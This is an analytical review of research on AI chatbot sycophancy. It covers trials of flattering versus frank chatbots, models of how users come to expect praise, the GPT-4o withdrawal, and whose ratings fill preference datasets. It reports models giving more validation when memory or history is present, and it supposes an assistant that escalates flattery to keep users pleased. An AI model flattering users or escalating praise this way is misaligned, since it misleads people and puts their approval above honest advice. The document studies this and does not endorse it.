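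The advantage of sycophancy does not seem to have faded as the advantage of warmth did in Kirk's trial, but the two results are compatible. At the rate of decline in Kirk's trial, an 11-point advantage would still be about 7 points after 12 sessions. The session measures reported in the three-week study also cover understanding, helpfulness, mood, certainty and intention to act, but not how engaging the chatbot was. Helpfulness was stable in Kirk's trial too.

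Once a week, participants reported how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. They still favoured people, but by 0.37 points less (on a seven-point scale) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Most of this difference appeared early, and it persisted. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though it spent no less time with other people. Prior trust in AI advice did not significantly change any of the main results.

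In the fifth study, 500 other people had three turns with each of the three chatbot styles, in random order and without labels, and then picked the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%. The published test statistic implies that the other two received 125 and 102 votes, or 25% and 20%. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

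This choice is more like the judgments in preference data than the weekly questionnaires are, but people made it after only a few minutes with each style. Nobody offered the same choice to people who had just spent three weeks with one of the chatbots. Doing so would show whether long exposure to agreement makes people tire of it or choose it even more often, which separate ratings of a single chatbot can't show.

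### Social responses to a computer over 40 days

People may also become more sensitive to a computer's social cues as they get used to it. *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) followed 25 people who talked at home each day for six weeks with an animated exercise counsellor. The participants, 23 of them women, were aged 55 to 68 and wore pedometers. Each conversation ended with a question about how many minutes they had walked the day before. The character asked 13 people this question, and the other 12 saw it as text.

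The researchers reasoned that people like to make a good impression, so they might avoid the system after a lazy day. To test this, they estimated how strongly the previous day's step count predicted whether a person logged in. The published coefficients give the strength of this link, in log-odds per unit of steps, as

- character: 0.18 + 0.030 × day
- text: 0.77 − 0.012 × day

| Day | Character | Text |
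|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 1.38 | 0.28 |

The link was at first weaker with the character than with text, though not significantly, but became stronger after about two weeks. A one-day experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion from a six-week one. Pfeifer and Bickmore had expected the effect to fade in both groups as people got used to the system.

The growth in the character group and the difference between the two trends were both statistically significant. The decline in the text group was only about 1.2 times its approximate standard error, so the link in that group may have been stable. The significant results are also fragile, because the study had only 25 people and both groups had spent ten minutes with the same character before the final question. People may also have logged in more after active days because they were healthier or less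 busy, not because they wanted to impress. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that social responses to computers always weaken with exposure. Whether a response grows or fades may depend on how the system presents itself.

### Why did feeling understood rise in one trial and fall in another?

Participants in the three-week trial felt increasingly understood, but in Kirk's trial, ratings of feeling understood fell by an average of 1.70 points a week on the 100-point scale. The decline was 0.50 points steeper for each unit of dose. Relationship-seeking models still made people feel more understood overall, by about 10 points.

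A third trial also found an upward trend, on a related measure. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's had information from a survey they had filled in, and the third group's had neither. In all three groups, people felt about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it increasingly competent and useful.

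| Trial | What varied | Topics | When people rated understanding or closeness | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | Emotions or UK policy | Weekly for four weeks | Fell |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Agreement or challenge | Choices of doubtful wisdom | After each of 12 sessions in three weeks | Rose |
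| Akbulut and colleagues | Personal information | Relationships | After each of five daily sessions | Rose |

The chatbot's style is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict, because the direction of change was the same across styles within each trial. Kirk's coefficients imply a fall of about 1.2 points a week even with the most reserved model, and about 2.2 with the warmest. In the three-week trial, people felt more understood over time even by the neutral chatbot. Style did affect the speed of change, as relationship-seeking steepened the fall and sycophancy steepened the rise. Perhaps repetition makes a chatbot's claims to have feelings and a past less convincing, but not its agreement, though no trial has tested this.

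Differences in chatbot memory do not explain the conflict either. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and people in both halves felt less understood over time. Akbulut and colleagues found that memory did not significantly affect how quickly closeness grew. In the three-week trial, people felt more understood even though the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

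The evidence on topics is less conclusive. Emotional conversations made Kirk's participants feel 3.5 points more understood than political ones did, but the decline occurred with both. That seems to rule out a simple split between personal and impersonal topics, though support may matter more in the narrower case of asking for advice about something one may have done wrong. Topic can affect how attitudes develop. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a 28-day study of 981 people carried out with OpenAI, found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal.

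The timing of the questions may explain part of the conflict, but this is a guess. Kirk's participants first rated how understood they felt after five conversations, which is when the trial by Akbulut and colleagues ended. If the feeling grows during the first few conversations and declines later, both results could be right. An early rise could also produce an upward trend over 12 sessions, even if the feeling then levelled off. But that would not explain why the feeling had already begun to fall in Kirk's trial during the second and third weeks.

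Longer trials do not always end in a decline. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week experiment from 2024 in which one of two groups reported increased attachment, perceived empathy and satisfaction.

The wording of the questions is another untested explanation. Kirk and colleagues combined three statements, about feeling connected to the AI, its awareness of the person's thoughts or feelings, and whether it "really understands me". Someone might feel well understood right after a conversation about a quarrel with a friend, yet doubt later that week that a chatbot really understands them. The trials also used different language models and recruited in different countries. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking both kinds of question in the same trial, after every session and again each week.

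### Unpaid users and longer studies

Paid participants return because researchers ask them to, but ordinary users can leave, which complicates the results of trials such as *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave 9,586 newly registered users of Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore, either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Both personas used the same underlying model. Over the whole period, the warm persona increased the number of sessions by 8.1% and exchanges by 24.2%.

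The effect on sessions grew from 3.4% in the first six days to 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six. Over the same periods, the effect on total time spent shrank from 9.3% to 6.4% and then 2.6%. This looks like the split between liking and wanting, with people coming back more often but staying for less time each visit.

A simpler explanation for the shrinking effect on time is that many users had left. The average user had only 1.7 sessions in 18 days, so most must have been inactive in the later periods. The analysis still includes all 9,586 users in each period and counts those who had left as spending no time. If the warm persona always made active users spend 10% more time, but only a fifth of users were active, the average effect across everyone would be about 2%. The session figures don't shrink in this way because they compare total sessions in the two groups. However,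 they rest on a small number of returning users, and their increase after the first period is significant only at the 10% level. Li and colleagues also report no ratings of liking, so the experiment is better evidence that warmth brings new users back than that they enjoy it less over time.

Shorter messages are just as ambiguous. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion chatbot for 14 days. Their opening messages got 3.37% shorter each day, and were about 36% shorter by the last day. Yet they used the chatbot as often as before, and their average rating of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They had apparently learned how much they needed to write, so a developer would have been wrong to take the shorter messages as a sign of boredom.

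Researchers disagree about how long these studies need to be. Some robotics researchers count three to five sessions as long-term interaction, according to *The impact of encouraging utterances*. It also cites a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion app Replika, whose trust and self-disclosure grew over time. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app, people with the app reported more positive emotions than a control group, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. Some benefits of talking to an AI can increase over weeks. But neither study compared a flattering chatbot with a frank one, so the findings may reflect good advice or the habit of reflection as much as validation.

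The year-long studies published in 2026 have the same limitation. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* surveyed 114 people from the 2024 experiment about a year later to find out what predicted problematic use. *Living with AI Companions* followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who took its first survey, only 439 answered the second, on average 362 days later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The remaining 331 were 28% of the original sample. Even if the study had asked all of them to rate flattering and frank responses, the ratings would have left out most of the people who began.

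## When users come to expect flattery

A user who no longer enjoys an assistant's compliments may still mind when the compliments stop. Someone who reads "Great question!" every day may take it for granted, then find an assistant curt for answering without it. This reaction makes more sense if the user's expectation level, the amount of praise they treat as normal, has risen. Habituation does not explain it, because losing something that no longer produces a reaction should hardly matter.

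### How past praise becomes a standard

Cool water feels warmer to a hand that has been in ice water than to one that has been in hot water. The psychologist Harry Helson explained such effects with the idea of an adaptation level, the stimulus strength that a person experiences as neutral. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) reports that Helson's work began with colour vision and later interested economists who studied welfare.

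In Helson's model, the adaptation level is the average of what a person has experienced so far. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, point out that this gives a dinner from last year as much influence as one from last week. They describe a widely used alternative in which the level shifts a little after each experience. If E is the expectation level and x is the amount of praise in the latest response, then

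E_new = E_old + a(x − E_old).

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the expectation changes. If a is 0, the expectation never changes, and if a is 1, it always equals the amount of praise in the last response.

Suppose a newcomer expects 4 units of praise and starts using an assistant whose responses contain 8. If each response closes half the gap between expected and actual praise (a = 0.5), the expectation rises to 6 after one response and 7 after two. Reaching 7 takes about 13 responses if a is 0.1, and about 138 if a is 0.01. The value of a for AI flattery is unknown, so a habitual user's expectation might take anywhere from an afternoon to months to form.

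If a habitual user expects 7 units of praise and a newcomer expects 4, a response with 5 units feels like a loss of 2 to the habitual user and a gain of 1 to the newcomer.

One very flattering response can make the ordinary ones that follow feel worse. In an example from Frederick and Loewenstein, with a set to 0.5, a person receives 3, 5, 12, 4 and 5 units of something pleasant, such as hours of sunshine, from Monday to Friday. Tuesday's 5 hours are a gain of 2 because the person expects 3. The same amount on Friday is a loss of 1, because Wednesday's 12 hours raised the expectation to 8 and it has only fallen back to 6.

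Expectations may also rise faster than they fall. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein proposed in 1998 that people adapt more quickly to improvements than to deteriorations, which would make a larger when x is above E. If an assistant's responses contain 8 units of praise half the time and 3 the other half, in random order, and a is 0.2 for increases and 0.1 for decreases, the expectation settles around 6.3. The average response contains only 5.5 units, so responses would, on average, slightly disappoint the user.

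A simple average misses other influences too. Allen Parducci argued that people judge an experience by where it falls between the best and worst they have known, and by how it ranks among the rest. If a salesman earns $0, $95, $100 and $100 on four days and then $90 on the fifth, the $90 is well above the midpoint of the range but less than he earned on most other days. Similarly, a user's reaction to a slightly less flattering response may depend on whether the assistant has ever given them a harsh one.

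People also ignore past experiences that seem irrelevant when they judge a new one. Frederick and Loewenstein note that a Christmas bonus probably doesn't make January's salary disappointing. In a 1953 experiment, lifting ordinary laboratory weights changed people's judgments of later weights much more than lifting equally heavy metal trays. A user whose assistant praises every poem might therefore expect no praise for a spreadsheet formula, or might expect praise from one assistant but not from another.

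Finally, Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant to the model for things that are pleasant in themselves, so that an average pizza can still taste good rather than neutral. If praise works the same way, a compliment that exactly meets expectations will still please. This may be partly why the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues kept some of their advantage after twenty sessions.

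### What research on customers adds

Marketing researchers use a similar comparison to explain satisfaction. In expectation-confirmation theory, a customer forms an expectation, uses the product, compares the experience with the expectation and adjusts. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Oliver models satisfaction as depending on both the expectation and the gap between expectation and experience. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu vaccination supported the model.

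The direct effect of expectation matters because it can work in the opposite direction to the gap. When a product is hard to evaluate, customers may rely on what they expected more than on what they got, as Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory* explains. Researchers call this assimilation. A simple version of the model is

satisfaction = pE + q(x − E),

where p is the weight of the expectation and q the weight of the gap. With p = 0.2 and q = 1, the habitual user in the earlier example has a satisfaction of −0.6 and the newcomer 1.8. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the habitual user comes out ahead, at 3.2 against 2.9. A higher expectation lowers satisfaction only if q is larger than p.

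q is probably larger for flattery, since anyone can see whether a response contains a compliment. The quality of advice is harder to check, so people who expect good advice may be more inclined to believe they received it. But this is an inference from research on other products.

Anol Bhattacherjee (2001) applied the theory to technology that people already use. *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* reports a survey of online banking customers. Customers whose expectations had been met were more satisfied with the service, and more satisfied customers were more inclined to keep using it. Those who found the service more useful were also more inclined to keep using it, though this link was weaker. Someone who finds a frank assistant disappointing may therefore rate it lower but use it about as much as before because it helps them.

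Customers also give more weight to bad surprises than to good ones, according to an overview from Newcastle University. The same overview says the theory treats expectations as fairly constant, although they change with experience, and does not explain why some customers remain dissatisfied with products that exceed their expectations. Another problem is that people may misreport their expectations to conform with colleagues or managers. Users might also be embarrassed to admit that they count on flattery.

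"Expect" can also mean two things here. In these studies, a customer's expectation is a prediction of how a product will perform, whereas a user's expectation level is the amount of praise that feels normal. Posters on r/ChatGPT who recognised the assistant's habit of opening with "Perfect" could predict the compliment, but some resented it. Conversely, a user who has read that a new model is blunt may predict a blunt response and still miss the praise.

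*The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes* compares two competing psychological accounts of how people feel when their predictions are wrong. In decision affect theory, surprise makes good outcomes feel better and bad ones worse. In consistency theories, people find any wrong prediction unpleasant because it suggests they can't predict events. Unexpected praise from a normally frank assistant should be especially pleasing according to the first account, but might be slightly unsettling according to the second.

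### How a raised expectation differs from habituation

Habituation and a raised expectation both reduce the pleasure of a familiar compliment, but they have different effects on how much people care about changes. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is miserable, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once he has come to expect the small cell, it feels normal and two more feet matter a great deal to him. If he had instead habituated, so that he reacted less to everything, he would be less miserable but would also care less about getting a larger cell.

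The table applies this distinction to praise. Each unit of loss counts as two because people give more weight to bad surprises. One habitual user has come to expect 7 units. The other still expects 4, like the newcomer, but reacts only a quarter as strongly.

| Praise in the response | Newcomer | Habitual user with a raised expectation | Habitual user with a weakened response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −8 | −0.5 |
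| 5 | +1 | −4 | +0.25 |
| 7 | +3 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 9 | +5 | +2 | +1.25 |

Both habitual users get less pleasure than the newcomer from a response with 7 units of praise. If the assistant then cuts its praise to 5 units, pleasure drops by 4 points for the user whose expectations have risen, but by only 0.5 for the user whose reaction to praise has weakened. Increasing praise from 7 to 9 units instead adds only 2 points for the first user, half the size of the drop, and 0.5 for the second. A developer who removed flattery would therefore upset the first user and barely affect the second, even though both had seemed indifferent to it.

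These reactions should be temporary. If the assistant keeps praising at level 5 and a is 0.5, the expectation falls from 7 to 6, then 5.5, then 5.25, and the loss halves with each response. The extra pleasure from more praise fades in the same way. If a is much smaller, a user might spend weeks getting used to a frank assistant, as some of Kirk's participants seem to have done with the reserved chatbots. A company that tested a franker model on habitual users for a few days would then measure their displeasure before much of it had faded.

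### Ratings of an accuracy-first chatbot

If most people now expect the validation that chatbots normally give, they should rate a chatbot lower for withholding it but barely higher for adding more. Naveed and Fain's November 2026 comparison of four chatbot personas offers a rough test. Only the 200 people who discussed policy questions rated the personas on respect and satisfaction, not the 198 who got feedback on emails. Naveed and Fain call the accuracy-first persona "objective".

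The objective persona scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect and 3.76 for satisfaction. The table shows how much higher the other personas scored after adjustment for the topic, people's familiarity with it, and their initial opinions and confidence.

| Persona | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | +0.81 | +0.52 |

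Trust was also 0.52 points higher for the default persona than for the objective one. Both sycophantic personas scored slightly, but not significantly, lower than the default on satisfaction.

The gaps in validation between personas were uneven, which could produce some of this pattern. On a benchmark made up mostly of personal dilemmas, the objective persona validated the user in 50% of responses, the default in 78% and both sycophantic personas in 94%. From objective to default, validation rose by 28 percentage points and satisfaction by 0.64 points. At that rate, the 16-percentage-point rise from default to sycophantic should have added about 0.36 points of satisfaction, but satisfaction fell by 0.12 to 0.17 points. The uneven gaps therefore don't seem to explain the whole pattern, although validation in personal dilemmas may be a poor guide to validation in policy debates.

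The rating scale may also be a cause. The default persona already scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so many people must have given it the top mark and could not have rated a more flattering version higher. A paired comparison would avoid this problem because people can always pick the response they like better.

People may also have disliked the objective persona for reasons unrelated to what they were used to. Its instructions were to push back directly, keep its answers short and skip unnecessary praise, so it differed from the default in several ways at once. It also lowered people's confidence more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default. Someone who had never used a chatbot might find that unpleasant too. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether people objected to how the persona expressed disagreement or preferred to have their views confirmed.

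The results therefore fit an expectation effect but don't establish one, since nobody asked the participants what they expected. If expectation is the cause, habitual users should have marked the objective persona down more than newcomers did. But half of the 200 participants used chatbots every day and only eight never used them, which leaves about two newcomers per persona. Naveed and Fain did not report ratings separately by frequency of use. Even if they had, only about 100 people used either the objective persona or the default. That is too few to reliably detect a difference in how much daily and less frequent users marked the objective persona down, unless the difference was about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

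Economists have a way to measure expectations that might also work for praise. Bernard van Praag asked people what income they would call "very bad", "bad", "insufficient", "sufficient", "good" and "very good", and took the midpoint between "insufficient" and "sufficient" as their adaptation level. In British data, this level depended mostly on the current year's income (a weight of 0.75), and less on the previous year's (0.16) and the next year's (0.09). Researchers could show people versions of a response with increasing amounts of praise and ask which seem cold, normal or excessive. If newcomers and habitual users answer differently, their expectations probably differ.

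Such answers need careful interpretation, because people can change how they use words without changing how they feel. Frederick and Loewenstein warn that this can make adaptation look stronger than it is. A habitual user might call a warm response "normal" because it is typical of chatbots, yet enjoy it as much as ever. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign people to a frank or a flattering assistant for a few weeks, then give everyone the same moderately warm response. If flattery raises expectations, people who had used the flattering assistant should rate that response lower. Habituation could also lower their ratings, so the test should include a response with no praise, which they would rate lower only if their expectations had risen.

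### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users were used to, with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained online that the new model was cold and abrupt, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of the older model's qualities. About a week after the launch, OpenAI said it was making GPT-5 warmer with small touches, such as telling users that they had asked a good question. It said these touches were not flattery and that its tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

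The reaction looks like a response to loss. People had received warmth every day, a company removed it overnight, and they objected strongly even though the replacement did better on most technical measures. The restored warmth included stock compliments, which should have lost most of their effect as users got used to them. Perhaps users did not much enjoy these phrases but still noticed when they were gone.

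However, the protests are not a reliable measure of how habitual users respond to losing flattery. People who preferred GPT-5 or noticed no difference had little reason to post, so we can't tell from the complaints what share of habitual users felt a loss. Protesters also valued GPT-4o for much more than flattery. They described it as a better partner for creative writing, a familiar voice, and a companion that had helped them through difficult periods. Some had built their work around the way it responded. GPT-5 also had a technical fault on its first day that made it seem less capable, which would have annoyed even people who didn't care about its tone.

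OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and some users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that those who had asked for its return in 2025 liked its conversational style and warmth. The low share might mean that most people had got used to newer models, as the update rule would predict. But GPT-4o was available only to paying customers, who had to select it deliberately, so many people who preferred it may not appear in the figure. Others may have stopped using ChatGPT. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would be hundreds of thousands of people.

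A better test would compare individual users' ratings from before and after the change. If expectation mattered, ratings of GPT-5 should have started lowest among the people who had used GPT-4o most, then recovered over the following weeks. New users who had never tried GPT-4o should have shown no such dip. OpenAI could check this if it also counted the people who left.

### When longer use brings more flattery

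An assistant may respond differently to newcomers and habitual users, because it can draw on a long history only with habitual users. The examples so far assume that both groups receive the same responses. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a history makes models more sycophantic.

The researchers asked 38 students at American universities, all regular users of AI chatbots, to replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with one based on GPT-4.1 Mini. The students sent it an average of 90 messages each, about coursework, recipes, health, travel and other topics. The researchers then gave five models each student's chat history along with ten personal dilemmas. They adapted the dilemmas from posts on the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used, choosing cases in which the forum had found the writer in the wrong.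 They counted a response as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses, and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of the cases they checked.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with the full conversation, and with a short user profile that a model had extracted from the conversation. The profile imitates the memory feature in many commercial assistants.

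| Model | Sycophantic responses without history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The memory profiles had a large effect on three of the models, but Jain and colleagues think the accompanying instruction to personalise the response may have mattered more than the information about the user. Random conversations from a public dataset, with no information about the student, also raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes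 matter more than its content.

The experiment measured whether the models failed to criticise people, rather than how much they praised them, and the students did not rate the advice. They rated explanations of political topics, half of which the models wrote with access to the students' conversations. The explanations came closer to a student's views only when the model had guessed those views accurately. In about half of the pairs, students rated the versions with and without history differently, so people can sometimes perceive the effect of their history on a response.

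Two weeks of use by 38 students can't show what happens over a year, and the researchers compared responses with and without history rather than tracking sycophancy as the history grew. GPT-5.1 also showed no significant change, which suggests that developers can build assistants that remember people without becoming more agreeable towards them. But if a model does become more agreeable, people with long histories would get more validation than newcomers who ask the same question.

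Everyday ratings could hide a habitual user's raised expectation of praise if the AI also praises that user more. Suppose a newcomer expects 4 units of praise and receives 5, while a habitual user expects 7 and receives 8 because of a memory profile. Both feel a gain of 1 and might give the same thumbs-up. A researcher who compared their ratings would conclude that experience had made no difference. If both had received 5 units, the habitual user would have felt a loss of 2.

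An assistant could keep a habitual user pleased by flattering them a little more each time. If praise rises by 0.1 units per response and a is 0.1, the user's expectation follows one unit behind, so they always feel a gain of 1. Psychologists use the term "hedonic treadmill" for the way such satisfactions wear off, so that people need more to feel the same. Once the praise stops rising, the gain disappears, and if praise returns to its original level, the user feels a large loss.

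Most of the trials described earlier gave everyone the same chatbot with no history, so the responses did not vary with participants' past use. But participants still brought expectations from their own assistants, and two people who use AI equally often may have received very different amounts of flattery. Frequency of use is therefore a poor measure of how much flattery someone has read. Researchers could ask participants to donate their chat histories, measure the praise in them, and record whether the assistant's memory was switched on.

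## Whose ratings fill the feedback datasets

Habitual users may come to enjoy praise less or expect it more, but this can influence an assistant's training only if their ratings reach the preference data. Developers and researchers get these data from paid annotators, feedback buttons in their products, public websites where people compare models, and research panels. A rater may supply one judgment or several thousand, and may have used the assistant for months or for two minutes.

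### Paid annotators

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI screened candidates for their ability to recognise harmful outputs and their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that supplied no training data did so 77.3% of the time. This level of agreement suggests shared standards, but it doesn't show whether the contractors were new or habitual AI users, because either group could agree this often.

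*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the raters in several early feedback studies. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who had answered demographic questions, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a degree, and the most common countries of residence were the Philippines and Bangladesh. The comparison covers age, gender, ethnicity, education and country, but not experience with AI.

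Anthropic relied even more heavily on a few people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company invited American workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to chat with its models and choose between two responses at each turn. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers judged these workers mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by which responses they chose, and kept working with the best of them throughout the project.

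Twenty-eight people supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's feedback, according to a demographic table in Kirk's comparison. All lived in the United States, and 23 were aged 25 to 44. Bai and colleagues describe datasets with about 162,000 comparisons, including some in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses. If those 28 people supplied 80% of them, each made about 4,600 comparisons on average, in more than a thousand conversations.

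Anthropic published the helpfulness part of these data. Sharma and colleagues used it and found that whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether a rater would choose it. Their finding therefore probably reflects the preferences of a few dozen people who rated the responses before ChatGPT existed. They had a lot of practice at rating, but few of them can have used an AI assistant regularly outside work.

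The workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, when chance alone would give 50%. A different small team might therefore have produced noticeably different data. The disagreement isn't evidence that experience with AI affects ratings, because both groups knew the models well.

Companies rarely publish such details about their current annotators. The 2022 papers therefore describe how the method began, but they are a poor guide to how much AI experience today's annotators have.

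### Ratings from inside the product

Many AI products now ask ordinary users for feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 of these products, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. They say there is little user research on these feedback tools and name one exception, a 2023 survey.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation*. Of these, 400 had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 331 had compared a regenerated response with the original. Daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings, with a Cramér's V of 0.166 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Because the outcome has only two values, the square of V is the share of variation in who had given thumbs ratings that frequency of use accounts for,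 which is less than 3%.

Daily users might also have given a rating because they read more responses. If everyone rates 0.6% of the responses they read, someone who has read 10 responses has a 6% chance of having rated at least one, and someone who has read 300 has an 84% chance. The survey therefore doesn't show that frequent users are more likely to rate any given response.

The respondents also don't represent ChatGPT users in general, as Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge. They recruited through social media, AI forums and Prolific, where they first screened people by asking about their chatbot use and whether they gave feedback. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 21% had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. ChatGPT was only six months old at the time, so the survey could compare daily users with occasional ones, but none of them had used ChatGPT for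 long.

Of 78 people who had never given any of these kinds of feedback, 27 said they hadn't known they could, which was the most common reason. Frik and colleagues also found that feedback tools are often hard to discover. Newcomers have had less time to find them, although some may press an unfamiliar button out of curiosity.

In actual use, people rate few responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes 372 people who used a chat assistant for programmers over nine weeks. They exchanged about 36,000 turns with it in 6,300 conversations, but gave thumbs ratings on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 people gave them, and at least two thirds of the users rated nothing.

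People also choose which moments to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that the users who give them are self-selected and may react mainly to notably helpful or notably bad responses. This could hide a fading response to flattery. A newcomer delighted by a compliment might press thumbs-up, while a habitual user who no longer cares about compliments would press nothing, so the data would include only the newcomer's reaction.

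### Why votes over-represent heavy users

A dataset of ratings counts votes, not people. Suppose that a share p of users are habitual and that each casts k times as many votes as a newcomer. The habitual users' share of all votes is then

share = pk/(pk + 1 − p).

Suppose 20% of users are habitual (p = 0.2) and each casts ten times as many votes as a newcomer (k = 10). If each newcomer votes once, 100 users cast 280 votes, and 200 of those (71%) come from habitual users. These numbers are illustrative, because the values of p and k for commercial assistants are not public. The table shows how much the result depends on them.

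| Habitual users as a share of all users | Share of votes if k = 1 | Share of votes if k = 4 | Share of votes if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| 40% | 40% | 73% | 87% |

The value of k depends on how many responses people read and how often they rate them. If sessions are equally long, someone who uses an assistant daily reads seven times as many responses as someone who uses it weekly. If both rate the same proportion, k is 7, and habitual users who make up 20% of all users supply 64% of the votes. If the daily user is half as likely to rate each response, k is 3.5 and habitual users still supply 47%. Their share of votes would fall to 20% only if they were one-seventh as likely to rate each response.

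The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) gives some idea of p. Of people who had ever used a language model, 73% did so at least once a week, and 55.5% of those regular users had started more than a year earlier, so about 41% of all users were both regular and long-standing. A stricter definition would require daily use, which about 26% of users reported. If daily users were no more likely than other regular users to have started over a year earlier, 14% of all users would qualify. The 20% in the example lies between these two estimates.

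The way a company asks for ratings affects whose preferences it collects. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. If a company does this for a random sample of responses, heavy users will answer more often because they read more responses. If it picks users at random and asks each of them once, a newcomer's choice counts as much as a habitual user's. In either case, people who have quit no longer contribute, so habitual users' ratings come only from those who stayed.

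### Public comparison sites

The vote log of Chatbot Arena, a public site since renamed LMArena, shows how concentrated votes can become. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 from about 492,000 voter identifiers. The identifiers come from network addresses, so several people in an office might share one, and one person might have several.

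Most of the analysis concerns 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change during the period. The most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of these votes, averaging about 70 each, compared with 2.5 for the rest. The 6% of identifiers that appeared over a span of at least a month accounted for 29%.

Even when few people vote often, those few can cast a large share of the votes. *3D Arena* (2025), which describes a similar site for AI-generated 3D models, reports that only 3.7% of its 8,096 voters cast more than 50 votes, and presents this as a sign of broad participation. But those 300 or so people cast at least 12% of the votes. The published figures don't show how far above 50 their totals were, so their share could be as high as 66%.

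How often someone has voted on Chatbot Arena doesn't reliably show how much experience they have with AI. The site's log doesn't record which other assistants people use, so a first-time voter may have used ChatGPT every day for a year.

Chen and colleagues found indirect evidence that voters bring such experience with them. When voters judged the same two unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers took identifiers seen for at least a month and compared each one only with itself. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later. Accounting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the overall trend.

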